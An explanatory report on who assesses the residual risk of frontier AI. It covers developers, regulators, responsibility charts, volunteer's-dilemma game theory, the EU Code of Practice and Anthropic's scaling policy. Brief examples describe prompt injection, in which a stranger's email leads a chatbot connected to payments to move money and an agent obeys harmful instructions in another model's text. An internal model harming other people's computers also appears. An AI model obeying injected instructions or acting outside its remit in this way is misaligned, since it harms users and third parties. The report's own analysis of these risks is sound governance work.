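# Responsibility for assessing residual risk across AI developers and regulators

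## Residual risk and the work of assessing it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. For a driver wearing a seat belt, it is the remaining chance of being hurt in a crash. In artificial intelligence, the job of assessing residual risk falls first to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer tests a new model, adds safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests, and then has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough for release. Several of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities require which safeguards.

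A developer that does all this well has still assessed only its own models. Two companies' models can interact, many models together can pose a danger that none poses alone, and some activities fall outside any law that a regulator enforces. People disagree about whether anyone assesses these risks and who should, partly because they use the same few words to mean different things.

### Before and after a safeguard

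Risk combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be, according to *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Inherent risk is the risk before anyone does anything about it. The Institute of Internal Auditors defines it as the risk that exists "in the absence of any management actions", as quoted in Fieldguide's *Inherent Risk vs Residual Risk*.

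Take an invented case. A chatbot with no safeguards would help criminals carry out 200 successful frauds a year, at an average loss of $5,000 each, so the inherent risk is $1,000,000 a year. The developer then adds a filter that stops 90 per cent of the frauds:

residual risk = 200 × (1 − 0.9) × $5,000 = $100,000 a year

The result depends heavily on the estimate of how well the filter works. If the filter actually stops 80 per cent, the residual risk is $200,000, so a fairly modest error about the filter doubles the result.

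The sum also covers only the fraud that somebody anticipated. ISO 31073, the international vocabulary of risk management, notes that residual risk "can contain unidentified risk"; the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) is an identical national edition. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) gives two common examples of residual risk in AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. A guardrail trained on past attacks may fail against a new one, and two capabilities may together create a risk that neither poses alone.

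Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. Suppose the same criminals would manage 15 frauds a year without the chatbot, using tools they already have. The filtered chatbot lets through 20, so it adds five, and its marginal risk is $25,000. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the general method as sensible. One possible baseline it gives is a world in which the criminal has no AI model, though some companies now use a competitor's model instead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise regards safety frameworks as especially valuable where a model is more than an equally effective substitute for existing tools. But changing the baseline can shrink the marginal figure without preventing any of the 20 frauds, which cost victims $100,000 a year in this example.

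Aggregate risk is the risk from all developers and their models together, including risk from how they interact. Residual fraud from ten companies with chatbots like this one might total $1,000,000 a year. The total might be far lower if the same criminals spread their attempts across the companies, or higher if criminals use one company's model to write letters and another's to imitate a relative's voice on the telephone.

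### The wording in law and guidance

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires a risk management system for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants; general-purpose models are covered in a separate chapter. In the text as of 27 July 2026, published on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, paragraph 5 requires risk management measures that ensure the "relevant residual risk associated with each hazard" and the "overall residual risk" of the systems "is judged to be acceptable". The same paragraph sets an order of preference: designing out risk as far as technically feasible, then controlling what design cannot remove, then giving information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that will use the system.

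The clause does not specify who makes this judgement. The neighbouring paragraphs are addressed to providers, roughly the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, so the natural reading is that the provider judges, at least initially. In context, "overall" covers only the hazards of a provider's own system, and nothing in the article requires the provider to account for the effects of a rival's system.

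The paragraph also does not define "acceptable". *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the term partly through an older principle of safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company keeps reducing a risk until reducing it further would be unreasonable in practice. That would supply a test, but someone would still have to apply it.

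NIST's framework defines residual risk in two slightly different ways. The chapter on framing risk defines it as "risk remaining after risk treatment", where treatment means any step taken to modify the risk. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists what organisations should do, defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". In the fraud example, the residual risk is $100,000 under the first definition. Read literally, the second could exclude the fraud altogether, because the filter has mitigated it, and include only risks that nobody has acted on. The rest of this report uses the first definition because it is more useful. NIST is revising the framework.

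The *Core* chapter also calls for evidence that a system's residual risk does not exceed the risk tolerance, the level of risk a decision-maker has said it will accept. NIST does not prescribe that level. Where no guideline exists, it asks organisations to define a reasonable tolerance of their own. Many of the disputes about AI developers arise because a company can measure risk carefully without ever saying how much it would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that without defined tolerances, it can be unclear what residual risk a developer considers acceptable, and the developer's own staff then struggle to tell whether the safeguards are strong enough.

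### Five jobs that go by one name

Saying that a company "is responsible" for a risk may mean that it should identify the risk, estimate it, decide whether it is acceptable, reduce it, or check the work. One organisation can do all five tasks, but it does not have to, and they require different skills.

Identifying a risk means finding it and describing what could happen, what could cause it, and who could be affected. Past accidents are the usual guide, but a poor one for events that have never occurred. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists this difficulty among the field's unsolved problems.

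Estimating a risk means assigning a likelihood and a severity to it once someone has identified it. Frontier developers do this mainly through capability assessments, which test what a model can do, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that the results are not measures of risk by themselves. A test can show that the chatbot writes a persuasive fraudulent letter, but other evidence is needed to estimate how many criminals will ask for one and how many recipients will pay.

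Deciding whether a risk is acceptable is different from estimating it, since two people who agree on the figure of $100,000 can disagree about whether the public should bear it. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier AI developers mostly apply capability thresholds from their own safety frameworks, and they apply them differently. Those frameworks also tend to treat each risk separately, and the criteria for accepting a model's combined risks are often absent or implicit.

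Whoever can change the model or the way people use it is responsible for reducing the risk. That is often the developer, but a bank that offers its customers a chatbot can also limit what the chatbot may do with their accounts.

The remaining job is checking. In an audit, a party independent of those who did the work examines it against stated claims or criteria. Some auditors are more independent than others. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and in some cases could veto publication of bad results. Checks can also become form-filling. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. They borrow the term "paper safety" from safety engineers to describe a case that rubber-stamps a decision.

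Five types of organisation take part in assessing residual risk. Developers train and release models. Deployers build those models into products and services, or use them in their own operations. Evaluators test models and safeguards, sometimes as part of the developer and sometimes as outside contractors. Regulators are public bodies with legal powers over the companies and activities in their remit. Standards bodies write technical standards that laws, contracts or audits may rely on.

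*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, in which participants could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The survey separated three grounds for holding someone responsible: being able to address a risk, being obliged to, and being the party whose failure to act lets the harm happen. Experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors, a group that included governments, regulators and standards bodies. These results are opinions about who ought to act. They don't show who does act, or how these two large groups should divide the work.

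### Doing the work and answering for it

Project managers have a simple tool for this problem, the responsibility assignment matrix. It is a chart with tasks down the side and people or organisations across the top, and each cell holds one of four letters:

- R, responsible: does the work.
- A, accountable: answers for the result, and approves it.
- C, consulted: gives advice before the decision.
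- I, informed: hears about progress or the outcome.

Several people may be responsible (R) for the same task, but under a common view of the method only one may be accountable (A), because two accountable people could each blame the other.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its fraud filter is good enough. The safety team runs the tests (R), an outside specialist in financial crime advises on what to test (C), the regulator receives a copy of the findings (I), and the chief executive approves the release (A). If the tests turn out to be careless, the team did its job badly, but the chief executive, as the accountable person, still has to answer for the release even though she delegated the testing.

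The holder of the A is close to what risk managers call the risk owner, the person or body that must ensure a risk is assessed and answer for the decision to accept or reduce it. The ISO vocabulary that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted defines the owner as someone with "the accountability and authority to manage risk". An owner needs both, so a regulator that takes the blame for a risk it has no power to inspect does not really own it.

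Most guidance assigns these roles within one organisation. NIST asks for documented roles that are clear "throughout the organization", and for executive leadership to take responsibility for decisions about risk. The ISO vocabulary covers "risks faced by organizations", and defines an organisation broadly enough to include a partnership or a public authority. Two companies could therefore own a risk jointly, but they would first have to agree that they do. The guidance is less specific about responsibility across companies. NIST writes that all the actors involved "share responsibilities" for a trustworthy system, and elsewhere refers to the "joint responsibility of all AI actors". On the chart, this would mark every actor as responsible but none as accountable.

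### Where a risk can lose its owner

An unassigned risk is one that no body is required to assess. It can arise in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

One gap in risk assessment arises between organisations. For example, a developer tests its model as a chatbot, a deployer connects it to a payment system, and each assumes the other has checked what happens when a stranger's email contains hidden instructions to move money. According to NIST, developers often do not know how others will use a system, deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer never considered, and the two may measure risk in ways that do not align. Someone who examined the model and the payment system together could find the problem, so the remedy is largely contracts and shared information.

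A risk may also be visible only when it is added up across developers. Ten developers might each correctly report that their residual fraud is within their own tolerance, while the total is more than the public would accept. No contract between one developer and its customers would reveal this, because neither side sees the residual fraud of the other nine. GovAI raises a related worry that if developers assess risk relative to their competitors, it could "go unnoticed, but accumulate over time".

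A risk may also fall outside every body's remit. Article 9 of the AI Act is a small example. Its third paragraph limits the article to risks that may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated through the design or development of a system, or by providing adequate technical information about it. That is a sensible limit on what to demand of a provider, but the remaining risks need to be covered elsewhere, perhaps by other laws. Models that a developer uses only within the company are a larger example. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally first. Ziosi and colleagues report questions about regulatory gaps for this use in some jurisdictions, as well as research suggesting that companies may largely lack internal rules for deciding on it.

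The table below is invented. In it, Alder and Birch are developers, a testing contractor works for both, a regulator oversees models on public sale, and a standards body writes test methods. Each row describes the job of assessing one risk.

| Risk to assess | Alder | Birch | Testing contractor | Regulator | Standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's chatbot helps a criminal commit fraud | A | I | R | I | C |
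| At the join: Birch's agent obeys harmful instructions in text from Alder's model | C | A | R | I | C |
| In the total: fraud through both companies' products adds up to a serious harm | C | C | R | A | I |
| Outside every remit: an unreleased model in internal use damages other people's computers | C | C | C | I | I |

Every cell in the table has a letter, but no organisation is responsible for assessing the internal model. A contract between Alder and Birch makes Birch responsible for the join, and the statute makes the regulator responsible for the total residual risk of products on sale. Neither covers the internal model, because the statute applies only from public sale, the contractor's agreements cover models about to be released, the standard applies to products, and both companies' safety frameworks take effect at release. All five organisations are available to give advice or receive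 a report on the internal model, but none is required to ask for that advice or write that report.

The gap is easy to miss because the row looks as full as the others. If Alder and Birch let their contract lapse, the A in the second row would become another C, and the chart would look just as full. Real organisations seldom have a chart like this one, because each charts only its own duties. Alder's chart would list its products, and the regulator's would list its statutory functions. The fourth row would appear on neither, so somebody would have to identify the risk before anyone could notice that it had no owner.

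## Why a risk that several bodies could assess may be assessed by none

A risk that no body is responsible for assessing can go unassessed even when several bodies would suffer from the harm. Each of them has a reason to look into the risk, so it seems likely that at least one will. Economists, lawyers, philosophers and engineers have offered different explanations of why all of them may fail to, and these explanations call for different remedies.

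### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game in which one player's effort is enough to benefit everybody. Suppose N bodies would each gain b if somebody assessed a shared risk. Any body that does the assessment spends effort worth c, which is less than b. Each body decides without knowing what the others will do. If two of them act, both spend the effort and the second assessment adds nothing. If none acts, they all get nothing.

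If only one body could assess a risk, it would do so. If others could also assess it, each body would prefer that another did, so its best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Game theorists usually solve such a game by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing its own choice alone.

Since the bodies are identical, suppose each holds back with the same probability q, where q is between 0 and 1. This is an equilibrium only if acting and holding back are equally good, because otherwise every body would simply pick the better option. Acting yields b − c for certain. Holding back yields b unless all the other N − 1 bodies also hold back, which happens with probability q^(N−1). So:

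b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1))

This simplifies to q^(N−1) = c/b, and therefore q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). Nobody does the assessment if all N bodies hold back, which has probability q^N:

chance that nobody acts = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

Suppose the assessment costs $1 million and is worth $10 million to each body, so that c/b is 0.1.

| Number of bodies | Chance that a given body acts | Average number of assessments | Chance that nobody acts |
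|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 2.2 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7% |

Adding more bodies makes it more likely that none of them does the assessment, although the chance never rises above c/b, which is 10 per cent here. The cost of the assessment matters more. If it were half of what the assessment was worth to each body, the chance that nobody acts would be 25 per cent with two bodies and 46 per cent with ten. In the table, ten bodies carry out more than two assessments on average when one would do, and about one time in thirteen they carry out none.

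The game has N other equilibria, one for each body, in which that body always acts and the rest never do. No body has a reason to change what it does, because the one that acts would lose its net gain of $9 million by stopping, and the others already receive $10 million at no cost. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, notes that players usually cannot reach these equilibria without coordination.

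Naming an owner is one way to coordinate. Once everyone knows which body is supposed to act, that body acts because it expects the others to hold back, and they hold back because they expect it to act. The owner gains b − c, or $9 million, which is also each body's expected gain in the random equilibrium, so it is no worse off. With ten bodies, the total gain rises from $90 million to $99 million.

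A penalty is unnecessary if the assessment is worth more to the owner than it costs. For aggregate risk it may be worth less, because most victims of ten companies' combined fraud would be members of the public. An owner to whom the assessment is worth only $500,000 will not spend $1 million on it just because somebody has named it as the owner. It would also need a budget, or a legal duty with a penalty attached.

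### How people play the game

In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané staged a seizure and found that bystanders were less likely to report it when they believed more people were present. The usual explanation is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible when others could help. Another possible explanation is that people who see others doing nothing conclude that nothing is wrong. A regulator might similarly take the inaction of other bodies as a sign that a risk is small.

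The best-known story about bystanders is misleading. Newspapers claimed that almost 40 neighbours watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 without calling the police, but *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) notes that later research found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses. The paper adds that each group in the 1968 bystander experiment had only one real participant. The experiment therefore showed that individuals were less likely to help in larger groups, but not whether victims were less likely to get help from anyone.

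Kopányi-Peuker tested the game with 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia. If anyone in a group volunteered, every member received €10, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. The formula above predicts that a group of 15 would have no volunteer 48 per cent of the time at the lower cost and 79 per cent at the higher. But all twelve groups of 15 had at least one volunteer, as did the four larger groups, which had 39 or about 100 members. Among groups of three, only 67 per cent had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41 per cent at the higher.

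Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, also found that larger groups were less likely to end up without a volunteer, even though each member was less likely to come forward. They explain this with a model in which people's choices are partly random, which makes it likely that someone in a large group will act. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, shows that large groups can also succeed in theory if the players have some aversion to ambiguity.

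The experiments partly support the idea that people hold back when others could act, but they contradict the prediction that larger groups are more likely to end up with no one acting. Students playing once for €10 are a poor substitute for regulators, but if the results carry over at all, a risk that only two or three bodies can assess is more worrying than one that fifty university laboratories could study.

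Some people also like to volunteer. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, asked participants whether they would give up $1 or $4 to help an unlucky member of their group, and let them choose how quickly to offer. Between 15 and 36 per cent behaved as if they preferred to be the one who paid, even when somebody else might. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the experimenters publicly identified the donor. A research institute might similarly assess a neglected risk because it would get the credit.

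Some bodies can assess a risk more easily than others. The random equilibrium then has the absurd implication that the body that could do the work most easily is the least likely to do it. In Diekmann's example, three people watch somebody drown, and only one of them can swim. The calculation predicts that the non-swimmers are more likely to jump in than the swimmer.

Diekmann tested this with students in Mannheim, and pairs behaved more sensibly. When acting cost one player 10 points and the other 50, players with the low cost held back 5 per cent of the time and players with the high cost 81 per cent. With costs of 40 and 50, the figures were 33 and 55 per cent. But in groups of five, where one player had a cost of 40 and four had a cost of 50, the player with the lower cost held back 70 per cent of the time and the others 44 per cent. It may therefore be unwise to rely on the best-placed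 developer or regulator to volunteer when several others could assess the risk.

In the basic model, players cannot communicate, although companies and regulators can ask each other who is doing an assessment. Diekmann found that the question of what a rational player should do has a definite answer only if the players can communicate freely. The model also assumes that everyone knows about the risk, that one body can do the assessment alone, and that the assessment will be useful. Other explanations cover cases where these assumptions are false.

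### Regulators with overlapping powers

In 2003, the American law professor William Buzbee used the term "regulatory commons" for problems that several regulators could address but for which none is clearly responsible. The term recalls the shared pasture that herders overgraze because nobody owns it, but the result in a regulatory commons is neglect.

Buzbee argues that regulators have little incentive to act on such a problem. A regulator that leaves it alone is unlikely to be blamed, because others could have acted too. If it acts, it cannot control the other regulators, whose decisions may make its rules ineffective, and it is unlikely to get credit for any improvement. Buzbee adds that regulators are especially reluctant to depart from the status quo when the harm is widespread and legal powers are fragmented.

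A banking regulator, a telecommunications regulator and a consumer protection agency could each investigate criminals who combine two companies' chatbots to commit fraud. If the banking regulator imposes strict checks on transfers, the criminals may ask for gift cards instead, which are outside its remit. The regulator would have spent money and annoyed the banks, but total fraud might hardly change.

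This is worse than the volunteer's dilemma, in which a body that pays for the work always gets the benefit. In the earlier example, an assessment cost $1 million and was worth $10 million. If other regulators' decisions reduce the chance that the assessment is useful to below one in ten, it is not worth doing, even for a regulator that is certain no other body will do it.

The theory predicts neglect when many agencies share responsibility for a problem and no single one would take the blame. It also suggests that a regulator will become more active if a scandal makes the public associate the problem with that regulator. Buzbee contrasts this with well-known theories in which officials tend to regulate too much. Overlapping powers can also add safety, because one regulator may catch what another misses, but only if at least one of them checks for the problem.

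A remedy has to change the incentives. Giving one agency the duty to assess the combined fraud makes it easier to blame that agency for inaction and credit it for success. The agency would still need some influence over the other agencies, or its assessment might not affect their rules.

### Many contributors and nobody to blame

Blame may be hard to assign even after a disaster. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

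Two common ways of dealing with the problem are hierarchical responsibility, which places the blame on whoever is in charge, and collective responsibility, which places it on the whole group. Thompson argues that both distort the idea of responsibility, and prefers to judge each person separately by two criteria. A person meets the causal criterion if their actions or omissions contributed to the outcome, and the volitional criterion if they acted freely and knew what they were doing. An official may offer the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway under the first criterion, or that she did not know about it under the second.

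In the earlier example of a chatbot connected to a payment system, suppose a stranger's email gets it to move money. The developer, the deployer and the bank all contributed, but each has a fairly good excuse. The developer's engineers knew that their model sometimes obeyed such emails, but not that anyone had given it access to payments. The deployer's engineers knew about the payments but assumed the model would ignore emails from strangers. The bank knew only that both companies had tested their products.

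A company can plead ignorance more convincingly if nobody has examined a risk. It loses that excuse if it commissions an assessment and ignores the findings, so fear of blame could discourage companies from examining risks at all. This incentive would be weaker if courts and regulators treated a failure to make reasonable enquiries as a fault in itself.

Thompson's argument also implies that a responsibility chart cannot settle how much moral blame each person deserves. Making the chief executive accountable for a release assigns responsibility by rank. It does not excuse a tester who invented results or show that the chief executive deserves as much moral blame as the tester. An organisation can name in advance one person who must act and still judge everyone's conduct separately afterwards.

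### Accidents where two duties meet

People can also leave a risk unassessed without trying to avoid work or blame. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that engineers need a broader view of what causes accidents in complex systems. In her theory, people, software and organisations act as controllers that have to keep a system within safe limits. Each controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, information about its current state and an accurate idea of how it works. An accident can happen even when every component works as its designers intended, if one of the limits has no controller enforcing it.

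A risk is especially likely to go unassessed where two controllers' responsibilities meet or overlap. When they manage neighbouring parts of a system, it may be unclear which controller is responsible for the boundary between those parts. When both influence the same thing, they may give conflicting instructions, or each may leave a task to the other.

At a steel plant, a signal that told transport workers the state of a blast furnace stopped working, and nobody repaired it because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to do so. Jacques Leplat, who studied accidents in the steel industry, found that 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where groups worked together, although these areas were a small share of the total. Joint work may be more dangerous for other reasons, so the figure does not prove that confusion over responsibility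 caused the incidents.

The loss of a Milstar satellite resulted from a similar gap. The control software on its launch rocket used incorrect values from a data tape, and the rocket failed to keep the right orientation. Nobody had tested the software with the actual tape, because everyone assumed somebody else was doing it. In 1994, two American fighter aircraft shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. A surveillance officer believed she was responsible only for aircraft south of the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area to the north believed the surveillance officer was tracking aircraft there too.

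These people had no obvious reason to save themselves effort by leaving work to the others. They were mistaken about who was doing what, so stronger incentives might have made each of them work harder on the wrong tasks. The theory also predicts gaps between diligent organisations, particularly after one changes a product or procedure without telling the other.

The problem may be worse when the parties are further from a common manager, because communication becomes harder. At the steel plant, somebody senior to both departments could at least have ordered one of them to repair the signal. Two rival AI companies have no common manager, so they would need a contract or a public authority to settle who is responsible. In some cases the companies could fix the problem with little effort by comparing their lists of tests and looking for anything that each thought was the other's responsibility.

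### Bodies that are willing but unable to start

Even when a risk is known and somebody wants to assess it, the necessary information may be split between companies. Alder and Birch, the invented developers from the responsibility chart, are an example. Alder knows how many fraudulent letters get through its filter, and Birch knows how many imitated voices get through its own. The combined danger depends on how often the same criminals use both products, which neither company can work out from its own records.

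Alder might be willing to pay for the whole study, but Birch would still have to give a competitor confidential information about its customers and the weaknesses in its safeguards. The obstacle is therefore confidentiality rather than free-riding. Making Alder responsible for the study would not remove it unless Alder also gained access to Birch's records, or an outside body that both companies trusted could examine them.

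Unlike the volunteer's dilemma, this situation requires more than one willing participant. If five developers must all contribute data, and each agrees with an independent probability of 90 per cent, the full set will be available only 59 per cent of the time. With ten developers, this falls to 35 per cent.

The companies may also wait for each other. Suppose each company would bear $4 million in legal work and delays if it opened its records, and a completed study would be worth $10 million to each. If both take part, each gains $6 million. If only one opens its records, it loses $4 million and there is no study. Both taking part and neither taking part are equilibria, because in either case neither company can gain by changing its decision alone.

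If Alder knew all these figures, it could safely go first, since Birch would then profit by following. But Alder may not know how much Birch values the study, in which case it should go first only if it thinks Birch is at least 40 per cent likely to follow. If the study needed four other companies instead of one, and their decisions were independent, Alder would have to think each was about 80 per cent likely to follow.

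Delay is common even when one volunteer would be enough. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find someone willing to make an investment that benefited them all. About 84 per cent of groups succeeded, roughly two-thirds of them only in the last moments. Unlike the experiment, an assessment of how different companies' models interact might have no deadline.

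Institutions can get stuck in the same way. A regulator may wait for a standards body to publish a test method, while the standards body waits for the regulator to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Developers may then wait for both, because they don't want to pay for tests they will have to repeat. A deadline could help, as could an agreement in which each party commits to act if the others do.

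### When nobody knows how

A risk may also go unassessed because no adequate method exists. Leveson writes that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rely on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. Her examples include the fault tree, a diagram that traces a possible accident back to the failures that could produce it. A fault tree is less useful when the danger comes from an interaction nobody has thought of.

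Ziosi and colleagues warn that capability tests do not measure risk by themselves. This applies even more to a total across companies. If ten developers have each measured something different, adding their results will not give a meaningful figure.

In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, an assessment without a sound method is not worth the effort, possibly for everyone. All the bodies hold back, and they are right to. Making one of them responsible would then produce a report with little information, which might do harm if people took it as evidence that the risk was under control.

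It is hard to tell from the absence of an assessment alone whether the obstacle is incentives, confidentiality or the lack of a method. A better test is whether a body with enough money, authority and access to information can do one. If incentives or confidentiality were the obstacle, that body should be able to produce a useful assessment fairly soon. If the method is missing, that body should struggle too, or several competent teams should reach very different answers from the same information.

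Both explanations can be true. A good method would benefit every developer and regulator, so each has a reason to let somebody else pay for the research. An owner with a research budget could help develop a method, although that might take years. In the meantime, the owner could still reduce some of the harm, for instance by requiring that companies be able to shut down a malfunctioning agent quickly, even if nobody can yet estimate how often they will need to.

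## The case for making each developer responsible

If one party must be responsible for a risk, the obvious candidate is the company that developed the model. It has the training records, the test results and the logs of how customers use the product. It controls the safeguards, and it can delay a release or withdraw a model on its own. A regulator might also have the power to stop a release, but it would first have to learn from the developer what the model can do.

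In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of somebody misusing a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developers build and how they test them. He also argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, which leaves room for legal requirements. Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so he has an interest in who makes these decisions.

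Timing is another reason to make the developer responsible. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out that an aircraft becomes dangerous to the public once it flies, whereas an AI model might cause harm during training. They recommend doing most of the risk management before the final training run, partly because commercial pressure is lower then than just before a release. An outside body that first saw the model a few weeks before launch would miss most of this work.

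In its strongest form, the view is that the developer should assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and answer for the decision to release. A regulator's approval would not excuse a careless release. But the developer also profits from the release, so it has a reason to find that the remaining risk is small. Defenders mostly respond by dividing the work inside the company, so that the people who want to launch a product are not the only ones who judge its risk.

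### Dividing the work inside a company

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out this division in detail. The Code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. But the Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The safety and security chapter covers "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

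Commitment 8 of that chapter concerns who does what. A company can meet its central measure by assigning four responsibilities:

- Ownership: executives who run the risky parts of the business, such as the head of research or the head of product, manage the risks and delegate parts of the job to operational managers.
- Support and monitoring: a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, conducts risk assessments and monitors how the owners manage the risks. This person must not also run research or product development.
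- Assurance: a head of internal audit, or someone similar, tells the board or another independent body whether the whole process is adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.
- Oversight: a committee of the board, or another independent body, supervises all of this.

One reason to give a risk to the head of product is that they can change the product. If a separate safety department owned the risk, it could write warnings while the product team carried on. But the head of product probably wants to launch on time, so the monitoring role has to go to somebody whose own targets don't depend on the launch.

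The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk officer needs computing power because testing a model properly requires running it at scale. Smaller companies may use a simpler structure, such as giving oversight to one board member. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is written for a hypothetical developer. It draws mainly on the Code and has a separate section on risk responsibility.

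Campos and colleagues divide the work in much the same way but are stricter about the chief risk officer, who should advise and challenge the risk owners and never make the decision. Internal auditors should report to the board's audit committee, not to the managers they examine. The company would also keep a risk register listing each risk with its owner, its level before and after safeguards, and a plan of action.

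They also propose tying the owner's decision to a measurable limit. The company first sets its risk tolerance. It then chooses a key risk indicator, which measures how dangerous the model could be, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. Any two of these three quantities determine the third.

In the earlier example, a chatbot without safeguards would help criminals commit 200 frauds a year at an average loss of $5,000. Suppose the developer will tolerate losses of $100,000 a year. The share of frauds that its filter must stop is:

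minimum share stopped = 1 − tolerance / (frauds without the filter × loss per fraud)

This gives 1 − 100,000/1,000,000, or 90 per cent. If the next model could help with 400 frauds, the filter would have to stop 95 per cent of them. A filter that stopped 92 per cent would leave losses of $160,000, and under the proposal the company would have to halt development until it had a better one. Campos and colleagues admit that it is still hard to establish such links between a model's capabilities and actual harm.

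This proposal gives the developer nearly all the work, but in principle regulators should set the tolerance for risk to other people, such as the $100,000. They should do so through a democratic process, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Under the proposal, until regulators set a tolerance for AI, developers should state their own openly and consult the public about it.

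The European Commission's Code leaves more to the developer. Under Commitment 4, each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them in a framework that it sends to the EU's AI Office, and adds a safety margin for errors such as overestimating its safeguards. The developer may go ahead only if it finds that the model meets the criteria.

### One risk at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), shows how a developer accepts a risk in practice. The steps below come from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July, so some details may have changed by December. The policy was in use in November, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of it, according to Techkoll's Swedish summary, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför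 börsintroduktionen* (2026).

The risk in this case is that a model helps somebody make a known type of chemical or biological weapon.

| Step | What happens | Who does it or signs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability finding | Tests examine whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon | Anthropic's own experts, with outside testers where appropriate |
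| Safeguards | Classifiers block dangerous exchanges, vetted users get exemptions, and security controls protect the model from theft | The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the work and its resources |
| Residual-risk judgement | A Risk Report analyses the "leftover risk" for each threat and the risk overall | Internal experts draft it; colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, comment |
| Acceptance | The company decides whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer sign |
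| Notification | The decision, the report and the internal comments go to the company's overseers | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive them |

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with every model. Between reports, its Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant release decisions, and Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of any significantly more capable model.

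The residual-risk judgement depends heavily on how well the classifiers work. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built an automated system for finding ways around them, with the goal of doing at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a comparison with the bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September, and records the goal as complete about three months early. This is useful evidence, but Anthropic made the comparison itself, and a better search for flaws does not establish how many remain.

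A responsibility chart would show both Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer as accountable for the acceptance step. The officer also oversees the process that leads to the decision, a role that Campos and colleagues would separate from making the decision. The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the marginal risk of its models compared with its competitors'.

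Anthropic can accept an ordinary biological risk without any outsider's agreement. It requires an external review when the Trust asks for one, or when a report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. As further checks, at least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, a third party also reviews whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its risk judgement was right.

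The policy sets no numerical tolerance either. Anthropic commits to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Readers can follow and dispute that argument, but they cannot compare the result with a limit the company set beforehand.

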